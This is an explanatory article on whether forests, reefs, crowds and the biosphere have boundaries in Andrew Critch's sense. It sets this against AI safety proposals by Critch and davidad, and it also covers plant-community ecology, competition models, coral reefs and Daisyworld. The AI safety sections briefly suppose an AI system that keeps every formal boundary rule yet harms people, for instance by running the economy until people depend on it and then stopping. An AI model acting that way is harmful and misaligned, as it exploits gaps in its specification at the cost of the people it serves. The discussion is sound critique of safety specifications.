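# Ecosystems, species and loose collectives as entities without clear membranes

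## Boundaries in AI safety and what they require

Ecosystems, species and loose collectives have parts and a history, but no surface separates them from the rest of the world as a membrane does for a cell or skin does for a person. An ecosystem consists of the populations of different species that live in one place at one time, together with their physical surroundings. Loose collectives include crowds, publics and online communities whose members come and go. People depend on such entities and pass laws to protect them, but disagree about where they end and who may speak for them.

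Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, propose that an AI system should respect the boundaries of living systems. Andrew Critch developed the proposal in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, starting in July 2022. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) records that he wanted to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences because he thought they better mark real divisions in the world. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024) illustrates the proposal's appeal with the example of a bacterium. To respect it, an AI system would only have to leave its membrane intact, without finding out what it prefers.

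Critch's idea of a boundary has always covered more than membranes. Chipmonk (2023), a LessWrong writer who collects this work, quotes examples from him including a person's skin, a fence around a yard, a digital firewall, a national border and the lasting separation of two social groups. In 2022, Critch's start-up, Encultured AI, said it hoped that the principles for respecting boundaries are simple enough to carry over across species and scales of organization.

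### Critch's definition

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch defines a living system by four properties. It is

- (a) a part of the world,
- (b) in which one subsystem, the boundary, approximately separates another subsystem, the interior, causally from everything else,
- (c) whose boundary has an active side that carries influence outward and a passive side that carries influence inward, and
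- (d) whose boundary and interior together carry out a decision process that perpetuates all four properties, this one included.

To make this exact, Critch splits the complete state of the world at time *t* into four variables: the interior *V* (for "viscera"), the active boundary *A*, the passive boundary *P* and the environment *E*. For a person, *A* covers speech and movement, and *P* covers what reaches the senses. Together, the four variables must include the whole state without duplication, but they need not occupy separate regions of space.

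The separation in (b) is that of a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside, so that observing the outside reveals nothing more about the inside. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) traces the concept to Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. Critch calls his version an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is approximate because real boundaries leak, and directed because it has an outward and an inward channel.

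He measures the leaks with conditional mutual information. The quantity *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) gives the amount by which knowledge of *Y* improves a prediction of *X* for someone who already knows *Z*. Infiltration is the information that passes from the environment now to the interior and the active boundary one step later, without going through the boundary:

$$\mathrm{Infil} = \mathrm{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \;\big|\; V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

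Exfiltration is its dual, the information that passes from the interior to the passive boundary and the environment in the same way:

$$\mathrm{Exfil} = \mathrm{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; I\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \;\big|\; A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

"Agg" stands for any reasonable way of combining the values over time, such as the average or the maximum.

Suppose the environment contains a fair coin that is tossed at each step. If the interior copies the coin directly, infiltration is one bit per step. If the copy is wrong one time in ten, infiltration falls to about 0.53 bits. If the interior copies only what the passive boundary has already registered, infiltration is zero, although the result still reaches the interior one step late. Infiltration therefore excludes ordinary perception but includes radiation that passes through the skin and damages the cells beneath it.

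For property (d), Critch introduces a decision rule, a function that takes the present interior and boundary and returns probabilities for the next interior and next actions. The rule leaves out the environment, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Infiltration at a given step is the smallest average error that any decision rule could have, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another. A system has property (d) to the extent that some rule keeps describing it well over time, which requires that the system's own choices do not make the rule invalid later.

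This is a weak notion of decision, because the error measures how well the rule predicts the system, not how cleverly the system chooses. Critch remarks that living systems are often not very agentic, so a tree could plausibly qualify. He also defines a corresponding "situation rule" for the environment. When that rule holds up, the surroundings are hospitable enough for the system to continue, and Critch offers this as a definition of having a niche.

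### Self-maintenance and organizational closure

Describing a system with a Markov blanket does not show that the system produces its own boundary. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that pendulums, power grids and candles may all admit the kind of probabilistic description that theorists apply to organisms. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) similarly holds that the organism's activity generates the boundary and the blanket describes it afterwards.

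Biologists use the term self-maintenance for the work a system does to keep up the parts and boundary it depends on. Organizational closure is a more specific condition, in which a system's processes produce the parts that constrain those processes. A constraint here is anything that channels a process, such as an enzyme that speeds up one reaction rather than another.

The cell is the standard case. *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023) describes its central loop. The membrane creates chemical conditions inside the cell that differ from those outside and favour metabolism, and metabolism produces the components that form the membrane. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) explains that enzymes and genetic machinery belong to the same loop, since a cell uses them to make more of them. According to *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected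 Phase Transition* (2024), no molecule in a living cell catalyses its own formation, but the set of molecules as a whole does. A car does not produce its own parts in this way, since it does not build the cylinders that channel the force of its burning fuel.

Some systems fall between the car and the cell. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) places candles, tornadoes and the water cycle in this group because their processes sustain one another in a circle but do not necessarily regenerate the constraints that channel them. Like the water cycle, a forest recycles its water and nutrients, but it also grows the canopy and soil that shape this recycling, which makes it look more like the cell. Theorists have tried to extend the account beyond the single cell, and *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) mentions work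 on biofilms, the layers of microbes that grow together on a surface.

### What davidad wants from boundaries

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, used Critch's mathematics in a safety plan, the Open Agency Architecture of December 2022, which would check an AI system's policies against a formal model of the world. He conjectured that there is a set of features of possible futures, intelligible to humans, such that humanity very probably survives if all of them stay near zero. His main candidates for these features were violations of boundaries. A month later, according to the compilation, he named "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favourite target for AI.

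In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (February 2024), Chipmonk suggested to davidad that he meant the boundaries around moral patients (beings whose interests count morally), namely humans, then "to some degree" those of plants and animals, and maybe those of nations, institutions and other things. Davidad replied "yes, to first order". He also agreed with Chipmonk's suggestion that protecting boundaries would not be enough for safety, and that clean water, clean air and a small set of other things would need to be specified separately.

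The interviewer supplied the wording about plants and institutions, and davidad briefly agreed with it. It is unclear from this wording whether "degree" refers to how much something has a boundary or how much it matters. The wording includes single plants and animals but not forests or species, which would have to fall under "other things". The purposes davidad states in his own words are injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation.

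### The exclusion argument

For anyone who cares about forests or crowds, the proposal raises a worry that goes step by step:

1. The boundaries of living systems are the only limits on what the AI system may do.
2. Nothing has such a boundary unless it has all four of Critch's properties.
3. A forest or a crowd lacks at least one of them.
4. So the AI system is under no limit with regard to the forest or the crowd as such.

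A forest or a crowd has no clear boundary as such, although every tree and every person in it does. An AI system could respect all of those individual boundaries and still cut a forest off from the pollen and seed that renew it, or scatter an online community by closing its server.

Nobody in this debate quite holds premise 1. Davidad rejects it when he agrees that air and water need their own specification, and *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* presents membranes as a bare minimum of safety. The argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that the forest's protection has to come from something other than membranes and that someone has to supply it.

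Premise 2 relies on a stricter reading of the definition than Critch's examples do. For example, he lists the boundary between two social groups that avoid each other, but it is hard to see what decision process perpetuates that boundary.

The lack of a visible membrane does not establish premise 3, because Critch's variables need not correspond to regions of space. A better reason for the premise is that a forest or a crowd may have little interior. Most molecules in a cell interact with the outside world only through the membrane, whereas every tree in a forest is directly exposed to sun, wind and rain, and every member of a crowd sees and hears the surroundings directly. If everything that the environment touches directly belongs to the passive boundary, then a forest or a crowd is nearly all boundary. Property (d) is even harder for a crowd to satisfy, because a crowd has no settled way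 of deciding anything. Neither point is conclusive, since much depends on which variables one chooses and whether the resulting blankets correspond to real things.

### Four replies

Respecting human boundaries does not by itself require an AI system to protect the forests that humans depend on. A commenter on *Agent membranes* asked whether destroying all of someone's food sources without touching his body would pierce his boundary, and davidad answered "almost surely not". On his account, an action pierces a boundary if it makes the model of that boundary predict worse than it otherwise would, compared with a model that allows influence to cross the boundary anywhere. A starving man still takes in the world through his usual senses and acts on it through his usual movements, so the model still holds. Davidad concluded that sustenance, clean water and a hospitable atmosphere need separate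 goals.

Critch's notion of a niche would work better here, because a rule that protected the conditions a person needs to survive would cover the watershed as well as the person's body. But it would protect the forest only as a means to human survival. A treatment plant that supplied the same water would satisfy the rule equally well, and the rule would not protect a reef that no human depends on.

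Davidad's own remedy, a separate list of things to protect, is more direct. Such a list could include forests for their own sake. But an AI system that must not damage a given forest must be able to determine how far the forest extends and which changes count as damage, and those questions made the forest a hard case to begin with. A list also covers only what people thought to put on it. Part of the promise of boundaries was that an AI system could find them in the world without anyone having to list them. One commenter on the compilation doubts that any finite set of rules could ensure humanity's survival. He imagines an AI system that runs the whole economy until people can no longer manage without it, then stops maintaining the machines. People would die even though the system had crossed no boundary.

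Law and custom could also draw the boundaries. In a comment on the February 2024 interview, miyazono suggested that boundaries could formalize property rights or the sovereignty of communities and municipalities, although culture and local law determine these and they vary widely from place to place. Builders of AI systems could then match the boundaries that the law already protects. He added that some similar choices arise even for human bodies, such as when a fetus gets its own boundary, or how much ethanol one may feed someone before it counts as a violation.

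The reply gives up something that Critch valued. He expects boundaries to help different parties reach agreement because anyone can verify them in terms of information and causation, and he says he does not just mean "an arbitrary constraint or social norm". A line on a map has that advantage only among people who accept the map, though such lines already exist for many rivers, parks and towns.

The last reply treats boundaries as a matter of degree. Infiltration and the error of a decision rule are both quantities, so the mathematics does not require a sharp line between a cell and a forest. An AI system could take more care with whatever has more of a boundary. But bits of infiltration do not measure importance, since a sealed steel tank lets in less information than a person does. Property (d) rules out the tank, but it gives no reason why a well-insulated organism should count for more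 than a leaky one, and someone would still have to decide how much care a given level of infiltration warrants.

Some critics think the problem has little to do with forests. One commenter on *Agent membranes* predicts that any precise definition of a membrane will either leave easy ways to torture or destroy its owner without piercing it, or be unworkable because different agents' membranes would overlap all the time. Another gives the example of hurting Steve without crossing his boundary by creating minds he would care about, hurting them, and never telling him. If these critics are right, people need protection beyond the boundary rule as much as reefs do.

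### Four tests

All four replies lead back to a few facts about the entity in question, which four tests can bring out.

An entity passes the test of extent if its extent is not arbitrary, so that informed observers would draw its boundary in roughly the same place. This test corresponds to Critch's properties (a) to (c). Philosophers disagree about whether anything passes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is deeply controversial whether boundaries belong to the world or to the way minds organize it.

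Critch's property (d) combines the tests of maintenance and decision. An entity passes the first if it maintains its own extent, as a cell does by repairing its membrane, and the second if it makes decisions. An entity can pass one test and fail the other. A patient in a coma maintains his body but makes no decisions, while a committee may make many decisions and leave the upkeep of its members, rooms and rules to others.

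The fourth test is whether someone can consent or object on the entity's behalf. None of the four properties corresponds to it, but Critch and davidad both need it when they discuss specific cases. Critch imagines two paramecia, single-celled organisms, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. The exchange crosses a boundary, but it violates neither organism if each one's own decision rule led it to open up. In the interview, davidad describes a patient who agrees to have a surgeon remove a tumour. Without a provision for consent, an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgery. If it were guarding a forest, it would also stop a forester from burning undergrowth to prevent a larger fire, unless somebody had the authority to permit the burn.

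A healthy adult passes all four tests, while an infant needs a parent to pass the fourth. A tuberculosis bacterium passes the first three, if one accepts Critch's thin notion of decision, but hardly anyone wants an AI system to defend it. So the tests can show whether a rule about boundaries could apply to an entity, but protecting that entity requires a separate argument.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

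The mathematics of boundaries has advanced since davidad's interview, mostly outside AI safety. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) defines an object as a set that may change over time as long as it keeps the structure of a Markov blanket. This matters for things that move or replace their parts, such as organisms and reefs. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) introduces a "boundaried Markov process" for agents embedded in their environment. Theoretical biology has moved towards closure. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat Markov blankets as derived modelling tools and base agency on an organization that regenerates its own constraints and anticipates what comes next. Detecting a boundary or explaining how it arises does not settle what an AI system should do when it meets one.

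Davidad's programme has meanwhile changed course. According to the interview, he had obtained roughly £50 million for it from the British government, and it became Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British public research funder. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists Davidad as technical advisor. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that international agreement on letting powerful AI act only through verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely, and that the programme has turned to formal verification and the resilience of society. Her document does not mention the boundaries of agents or of living systems, but it names ecological and biodiversity modelling as a possible application. It also describes safety specifications such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the AI system did nothing.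 A forest could enter such a specification as a modelled quantity, for example its canopy cover, without anyone having to show that the forest has a boundary.

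## Forests and reefs as bounded communities

For more than a century, ecologists have disagreed about whether a forest is a single thing or a collection of plants that happen to grow side by side. The dispute bears on the test of extent because species that depend closely on one another should appear and disappear together, and informed observers should then be able to find where the community ends. If each species is instead distributed independently, any boundary around the forest is drawn for convenience.

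### An organism, a coincidence or a system

The American botanist Frederic Clements thought that a plant community is an organism. His basic unit was the "formation", all the vegetation of a region with an effectively uniform climate. In 1916 he wrote that a formation "arises, grows, matures and dies" (quoted in Nicolson 2013, *Community concepts in plant ecology*). It grows by succession, in which one kind of vegetation replaces another on the same ground. For example, mosses on bare rock build up enough soil for shrubs and then trees. Succession ends in the climax, the mature vegetation that the climate supports. Clements allowed only one true climax for each climate, and in 1936 he still considered climate "paramount" (Resasco, Vázquez and colleagues 2024, *Revisiting Clements and Gleason*). He saw a marsh in a forest region as an immature part of the forest, which would become forest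 if the climate stayed the same for long enough.

Most plant ecologists of the time rejected the comparison with an organism but agreed that communities were discrete, with real boundaries. They disagreed about where those boundaries were. According to Nicolson, Clements recognized three associations (the regional parts of a formation) in the entire deciduous forest of the eastern United States, while H. S. Conard, using European methods, described 71 in central Long Island alone. Because ecologists drew the boundaries so differently, their agreement that boundaries exist is weak evidence for the test of extent.

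In *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association* (1926), the American botanist Henry Gleason explained vegetation by two causes, migration and environmental selection. Every plant scatters seeds, most of them nearby and a few far away. A seed grows if it lands somewhere with suitable light, moisture and warmth. Neighbouring plants affect it only by changing those conditions. Gleason asked his readers to imagine new ponds dug in farmland. Wind and birds bring cattails to one, bulrushes to another and irises to a third, so within a few years the ponds look different although their environments began the same. He concluded that an association of plants is "merely a coincidence".

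His best example against boundaries is the Mississippi floodplain forest. In Minnesota, each mile of it looks like the next. Further downstream, new species gradually appear and old ones drop out, until after several hundred miles the flora has changed almost completely. No ecologist would put the two ends in the same association, but nobody can point to where one association stops and the other starts.

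In *The Use and Abuse of Vegetational Concepts and Terms* (1935), the British ecologist Arthur Tansley agreed with Clements that the parts of a mature plant community adjust to one another and that the community reacts to disturbance as a whole. He was willing to call it a "quasi-organism" but not an organism, because the plants of a forest's early stages are different plants from those of the mature forest, and because the same forest can develop from bare rock or from open water, whereas no animal has two opposite kinds of beginning. He also disliked grouping plants and animals as members of one community, partly because large predators range far beyond any given stand of plants.

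Tansley thought the more basic unit was the organisms together with the climate, soil and other physical factors with which they constantly exchange material. He called this unit the ecosystem. Ecosystems come in many sizes, and they overlap and interact, so a scientist has to isolate one mentally to study it. Tansley called this isolation "partly artificial". The word "partly" matters, since he also held that some systems are naturally more separate and autonomous than others, and that these are better integrated and more stable.

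His concept removes the need to separate the roots from the soil, but it creates another boundary problem. The air and water in a forest come from elsewhere and move on, and the definition does not specify at what point they stop belonging to the forest.

### What each view predicts

Field workers can test these views along an environmental gradient, a stretch of land or sea over which a condition such as temperature changes steadily. Suppose a botanist climbs a mountain and lists the species at regular intervals. If Clements is right, the list should stay much the same for long stretches and then change abruptly in narrow zones, called ecotones, where many species give way to others together. If Gleason is right, each species should have its own upper and lower limits, so the list should change gradually. Tansley's view fits a mixture, with sharper edges around the more autonomous systems.

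Gleason accepted that a single step can sometimes take an observer from one association into another, and he expected this wherever soil or some other cause changes abruptly. A sharp edge is therefore evidence against his view only if the environment changes smoothly across it.

The philosopher Christopher Eliot argues that later writers exaggerated the dispute. He thinks the two men largely agreed about what causes vegetation to grow where it does, but differed over how to build a general explanation from those causes. Gleason's text gives this reading some support, since he accepts that associations exist, that people can measure them, and that successions happen. Resasco and colleagues also find more common ground than ecologists usually assume. They add that neither man drew the curves that now illustrate the two positions. Robert Whittaker used those curves later for his own data.

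Some of the disagreement was real, though. Gleason thought one of his ponds might become a willow thicket and another a meadow, depending on which seeds arrived as each silted up. Clements would have seen both as stages toward the same climax.

### Edges in the field

Whittaker's studies of mountain vegetation, published from 1951 onwards and including one of the Great Smoky Mountains, did much to turn ecologists towards Gleason's view. Liautaud, van Nes and colleagues (2019), in *Superorganisms or loose collections of species?*, credit these studies with showing that plant species appear and disappear gradually along environmental gradients.

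John Curtis and Robert McIntosh reached a similar result in Wisconsin. *Towards establishing ecology as a science instead of an art* (Nicolson, 2001) describes a quick sampling method that let one person survey about a hundred stands of trees in a summer. To order the data, McIntosh marked quantities on plastic strips and rearranged them, starting with black oak at one end and sugar maple at the other, until the curves were as smooth as he could make them. Each species peaked at a different point, and no distinct associations appeared.

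This procedure favours smooth curves, but it could not create intermediate stands. If the stands had fallen into a few separate types, gaps should have remained however McIntosh arranged the strips. A greater weakness is that he ordered the stands by their trees rather than by their locations. The result therefore shows that intermediate forests exist, but not that they lie between neighbouring forests on the ground.

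Fossil pollen shows that towards the end of the last ice age, parts of the North American interior had woodland in which spruce grew with ash and hornbeam, a mixture with no close modern counterpart. As the climate warmed, tree species spread at different speeds and along different routes. Clements expected whole zones of vegetation to move ahead of an ice sheet or behind it, in Tansley's words, "as if they were strung on a string". The pollen record fits Gleason's view better. It does not rule out close ties between species over shorter periods, since species that separate over thousands of years may depend on one another for centuries.

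Other field workers did find edges. Liautaud and colleagues cite clear breaks in species composition on Mount Kinabalu in Borneo, on Kilimanjaro and on sand dunes beside Lake Huron. They also cite gradual change on mountains in Costa Rica and Mexico and on the shallow Antarctic seabed. They note that few of these studies identified the conditions behind the patterns.

Resasco and colleagues studied Pikes Peak in Colorado, where Clements worked for more than forty years. The mountain rises about 2,500 metres from the plains to alpine tundra, and at about 3,500 metres a narrow band of stunted bristlecone pines separates forest from tundra. The researchers found the lowest and highest modern records of each species that Clements and his wife Edith had listed in 1914, and tested whether the ends of these ranges clustered. Their measure, Morisita's index, equals 1 if range ends fall independently,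 as Gleason would expect, and exceeds 1 if they cluster.

The range ends did cluster, but only weakly. Neither they nor species turnover peaked at the heights of the ecotones, which counts against Clements on his own mountain. The test is limited, however, because it gives every species equal weight. At the treeline, the whole forest canopy disappears with a few conifer species, even though most of the listed species may be small plants that continue uphill. It can therefore be fairly clear where the forest ends even when it is unclear where the community ends.

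### How competition can produce both patterns

Liautaud and colleagues built a mathematical model in which either pattern can arise although the environment changes smoothly. It follows 50 species that compete at a series of sites. If *N*<sub>i,k</sub> is the abundance of species *i* at site *k*, then

$$\frac{dN_{i,k}}{dt} = r\,N_{i,k}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}N_{j,k}}{K_{i,k}}\right)$$

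Here *r* is the growth rate without crowding, and *K*<sub>i,k</sub> is the carrying capacity, the abundance that species *i* would reach at site *k* on its own. The coefficient α<sub>ij</sub> measures how much each individual of species *j* slows the growth of species *i*, relative to the effect of an individual of species *i*. Each species' carrying capacity follows a bell curve along the gradient, so without competition its abundance would rise and fall gradually.

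The outcome depends on the coefficients. Suppose two species have the same carrying capacity *K*. If α is 0.5 in both directions, a newcomer can grow among established rivals because the bracket equals 1 − 0.5, and the two species settle at two thirds of *K* each. If α is 1.5 in both directions, the bracket is −0.5 for the newcomer, so whichever species arrives first keeps the other out. The site then has two alternative stable states, and its history determines which one it is in.

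With 50 species, uniformly weak competition produces Gleason's pattern. Uniformly strong competition lets only the best competitor survive at each site, so one species abruptly replaces another along the gradient. The pattern closest to Clements's appears when competition is fairly strong on average and very uneven. The survivors then form cliques, groups whose members compete weakly among themselves and strongly with outsiders. A small environmental change can replace one clique with another, changing nearly all the species at once. No species in the model helps another directly, but a species can benefit when a neighbour suppresses its competitor.

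In the model, frequent or long-distance dispersal between sites blurs these edges into gradual transitions. A gradual transition in nature may therefore mean that the species are independent, or that migration has blurred a boundary between cliques. Similarly, a sharp edge may reflect either cliques or a change in soil. So neither the smooth curves of the 1950s nor the sharp edges on Kinabalu are enough on their own to settle the dispute.

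The model shows that a community can have a non-arbitrary edge without a membrane, though the edge's location may not be fixed. Where two cliques could each occupy a site, the line between them depends on which species arrived first. Protecting such a forest therefore means protecting the outcome of a particular history, which the environment alone might not restore.

Competition can make a community behave as a unit towards outsiders. Tikhonov, in *Community-level cohesion without cooperation*, modelled microbes that share ten food sources. Every microbe that can use a source gets an equal share of it, and a species grows if its shares add up to more than it needs to maintain itself. In one simulation, nine of the 1,023 possible species survived. One of the nine ranked only 29th for efficiency on its own, while the species that ranked fourth died out because the others had changed what was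 left to eat. When two such communities mix, the overall success of a species' home community is a better predictor of the species' survival than its own efficiency.

This resembles maintenance, since a community that has used up its food sources efficiently leaves little for invaders. But no member defends the community for the community's sake, and the model assumes perfect mixing, so it has no spatial edges. Tikhonov does not claim that these communities reproduce as organisms do.

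### Measuring collectivity

Clements and Gleason had no way to measure how closely a community hangs together. Zelnik, Galiana and colleagues (2024), in *How collectively integrated are ecological communities?*, propose one. They put the direct effects among species in a table, the interaction matrix *A*. Its entry *A*<sub>ij</sub> gives the effect of species *j* on species *i*, relative to how strongly species *i* limits itself. In a steady state, each species' abundance equals its carrying capacity plus the effects of all the others, or *N* = *K* + *AN*. Solving for *N* gives

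$$N = (I-A)^{-1}K = K + AK + A^2K + A^3K + \dots$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The term *AK* contains direct effects. The term *A*²*K* contains effects that pass through one intermediate species, and later terms contain longer chains.

The measure of collectivity is φ, the spectral radius of *A*, which is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. It is the factor by which effects eventually shrink or grow with each extra link in the chain. If φ is below 1, the effects of long chains fade and the sum converges. If φ is 1 or above, they do not fade, and the net effect of one species on another cannot be broken down into a sum of separate chains.

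Two species that help each other with equal strength *a* show how this works. The eigenvalues are *a* and −*a*, so φ = *a*. The equations *N*₁ = *K*₁ + *aN*₂ and *N*₂ = *K*₂ + *aN*₁ give

$$N_1 = \frac{K_1 + aK_2}{1-a^2}$$

A rise in the second species' carrying capacity therefore has a net effect of *a*/(1 − *a*²) on the first species. With *a* = 0.2, this is 0.2/(1 − 0.04), or about 0.21, so the direct effect accounts for almost all of it. With *a* = 0.9, it is 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, which is more than five times the direct effect. The rest comes from benefits that pass back and forth between the two species. If effects below 5 per cent count as negligible, chains of two links are already negligible in the first case, but chains of up to about 28 links matter in the second.

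The amplification requires both effects to have the same sign. If one species eats the other, so that one gains 0.9 and the other loses 0.9, φ is still 0.9, but the size of the net effect is 0.9/(1 + 0.81), about 0.5. A high φ means that indirect effects matter, whether they strengthen the direct effect or work against it. It does not imply instability, since this simple predator-prey pair can have a stable steady state at any value of φ.

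Zelnik and colleagues simulated 5,000 communities with φ between 0 and about 2. In those with high φ, removing one species affected others far away in the network, and a species' early response to a change poorly predicted its long-term response. Field workers could in principle look for both effects. A manager who wants to protect one species in such a community may have to protect most of the others too.

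φ bears on how far a community is more than a list of species, but it cannot show where the community ends, because someone has to choose the species before calculating it. Suppose an ecologist puts a closely knit forest in Borneo and a loosely knit desert in Arizona into one matrix, with zeros for all the effects between them. The spectral radius of the combined matrix equals the larger of the two separate values, so by this measure the combined "community" is exactly as collective as the forest.

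### Communities as individuals

Philosophers of biology have asked whether a community is an individual, meaning a particular thing with parts and a place in space and time. Kim Sterelny divides this question into how clear a community's boundaries are, how far it regulates itself, and whether it has properties as a whole that affect its members. A community can rank high on one of these criteria and low on another. Jay Odenbaugh defends the reality of communities on a weaker condition than Clements's, requiring a community's populations to interact but not to form anything like an organism.

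Philippe Huneman looks for groups whose members interact more with one another than with anything outside, and counts an ecosystem that meets this condition as an individual in a weak sense. The forest and the desert together do not meet it, because nothing passes between them. The criterion does not specify how much stronger the interactions inside must be than those with the outside, and on the Mississippi floodplain there may be no difference.

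Christopher Lean doubts that communities are often individuals. He recommends starting with particular populations and tracing their interactions outwards, so that the extent of the community depends on the starting point. Two observers who start with the same owls can agree on which prey and trees to include, but someone who starts with the soil fungi may map a different community in the same wood. This approach suits conservation, where people usually have some species in mind already. However, it gives the forest no single boundary, and those who choose the starting point partly decide what gets protected.

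### A test on a coral reef

A reef contains several things that might count as individuals, one inside another. The smallest is the polyp, a soft animal with a mouth and a ring of tentacles that sits in a limestone cup it has built. Its tissue separates it from the sea. It repairs that tissue and pulls back from danger, so it has an extent, maintains it, and makes decisions in Critch's thin sense.

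In most reef-building corals, a polyp copies itself by budding, and living tissue continues to connect the polyps and carry food between them. The resulting colony has a continuous surface and can grow over its own wounds, so it qualifies as an individual at least as well as the polyp does. When a storm breaks off a branch, the branch can grow into a new colony with the same genes. The number of colonies will then differ from the number of genetic individuals.

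Biologists call a coral together with its microbes a holobiont. Single-celled algae live inside the coral's cells and supply it with sugars, while bacteria live in its tissue and in the mucus on its surface. The coral's own boundary does not mark off this unit, because the algae inside it belong to other species and the bacteria in the mucus mingle with those in the sea. When the water is too warm, the coral loses most of its algae and turns white. It may then starve with its tissue intact, so protecting only the outer surface would not guard against one of the main ways corals die.

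A reef includes many coral colonies of different species, along with seaweeds, sponges, fish and the limestone that earlier corals left behind. A chart can show the edge of the limestone quite precisely, but the living community extends beyond it. Coral larvae drift in from other reefs, and some reef fish grow up among mangroves or seagrass. The limestone can also outlast the corals, so a reef may keep its outline after most of its organisms are gone.

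Gleason's account fits the arrival of reef larvae, which settle where currents carry them and conditions allow, much like seeds. It is a poorer fit for what happens afterwards. Corals and hard, chalky algae add limestone while waves and burrowing animals wear it away, and grazing fish clear seaweed from surfaces where young corals could settle. The inhabitants help to maintain the structure they depend on, which some theorists would call organizational closure. Tansley's concept of the ecosystem covers both the rock and the grazing, but it does not determine how much of the neighbouring seagrass to include.

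It is easier to argue that a reef maintains itself than that it has a definite extent. It more clearly fails the test of decision, because its fish and polyps respond to their surroundings but nothing decides for the reef as a whole. Neither a polyp nor a reef can consent, so people have to speak for both, and the interests of polyp and reef can conflict. Restoration workers break fragments from healthy colonies, grow them in nurseries and fix them to damaged reefs. A strict rule against breaching a colony's boundary would forbid this work, but a rule protecting the reef might require it.

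## The Gaia hypothesis

The largest ecosystem on Earth is the biosphere, which consists of all living things and the air, water, soil and rock they exchange material with. In the 1970s the British chemist James Lovelock and the American biologist Lynn Margulis proposed that the biosphere regulates itself. According to their Gaia hypothesis, named after the Greek goddess of the Earth, life gained control of conditions at the planet's surface soon after life began and has kept them habitable ever since. In 1974 they called this "homeostasis by and for the biosphere" (Hermida and Okasha, *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, 2025). Homeostasis means holding a variable such as temperature within limits despite disturbances, as a mammal's body does. If the biosphere does the same, it has a stronger claim to pass the test of maintenance than most of the forests and reefs inside it.

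Lovelock's first clue was the chemistry of the air. If a sample of Earth's air were sealed in a container with some surface rock for 10,000 years, chemical reactions would change both considerably, whereas Martian air and rock would stay much the same (Boyle, 2025, *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*). On Earth, organisms keep replacing gases that would otherwise be used up in reactions. This is good evidence that life alters the air, but it doesn't show whether life regulates anything.

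### Weak and strong forms

Much of the argument about Gaia comes from people using one name for several claims. Kirchner (1989), in *The Gaia hypothesis*, found that they range from the self-evident to the highly speculative. From weakest to strongest, his five forms are:

- Influential Gaia: life affects the climate and chemistry of its surroundings.
- Coevolutionary Gaia: life and its surroundings each affect how the other changes.
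- Homeostatic Gaia: the effects of life mostly stabilize its surroundings.
- Teleological Gaia: life stabilizes its surroundings for its own benefit.
- Optimizing Gaia: life makes its surroundings as favourable to itself as they can be.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two forms, since photosynthesis put oxygen in the air and the oxygen changed which organisms could live. The 1974 phrase "by and for" belongs to the fourth. Evidence that life has transformed the planet supports only the weak forms, but passing the test of maintenance requires at least the third to be true.

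### The Darwinian objection

In 1981 the biochemist W. Ford Doolittle asked how such regulation could have evolved. Bees keep their hive at a steady temperature because colonies that did this left more descendants. For Gaia to have evolved in the same way, organisms that help regulate the planet would have to leave more offspring than organisms that do not. Doolittle saw no reason why they should. An alga that used energy to cool the Earth would lose that energy, while every other alga would share the benefit.

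Selection among whole biospheres would avoid this difficulty, but it requires a population of biospheres. Richard Dawkins made this point in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), remarking that for such selection to work, the universe would have to be full of dead planets whose regulation had failed.

### How Daisyworld works

Lovelock replied with a model of an imaginary planet, meant to show that regulation can arise without foresight or planning. Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, gave its equations. Daisyworld is a grey planet with no clouds and almost no greenhouse effect, and its only life is black daisies and white daisies. Its temperature settles where the heat it emits equals the sunlight it absorbs:

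$$\sigma T^4 = S L (1 - A)$$

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴), *S* is 917 watts per square metre, *L* is the brightness of the sun relative to a standard value of 1, and *A* is the albedo, the fraction of sunlight that the planet reflects. Bare ground has an albedo of 0.5. With no daisies and *L* = 1, the planet absorbs 458.5 watts per square metre and settles at 299.9 K, or about 27 °C. *S* is well over twice the average sunlight that reaches the Earth. *Daisyworld* (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008) explains the difference by the Earth's lower albedo and its greenhouse effect.

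Black daisies have an albedo of 0.25 and white daisies one of 0.75. A patch of either kind differs in temperature from the planet as a whole by 20 degrees times the difference in albedo. On a planet with an average albedo of 0.5, black patches are therefore 5 degrees warmer than average and white patches 5 degrees cooler. If *a*<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of the planet that daisies of colour *i* cover, and *T*<sub>i</sub> is their local temperature in degrees Celsius, then

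$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = a_i\,(x\beta_i - \gamma), \qquad \beta_i = 1 - \left(\frac{T_i - 22.5}{17.5}\right)^2$$

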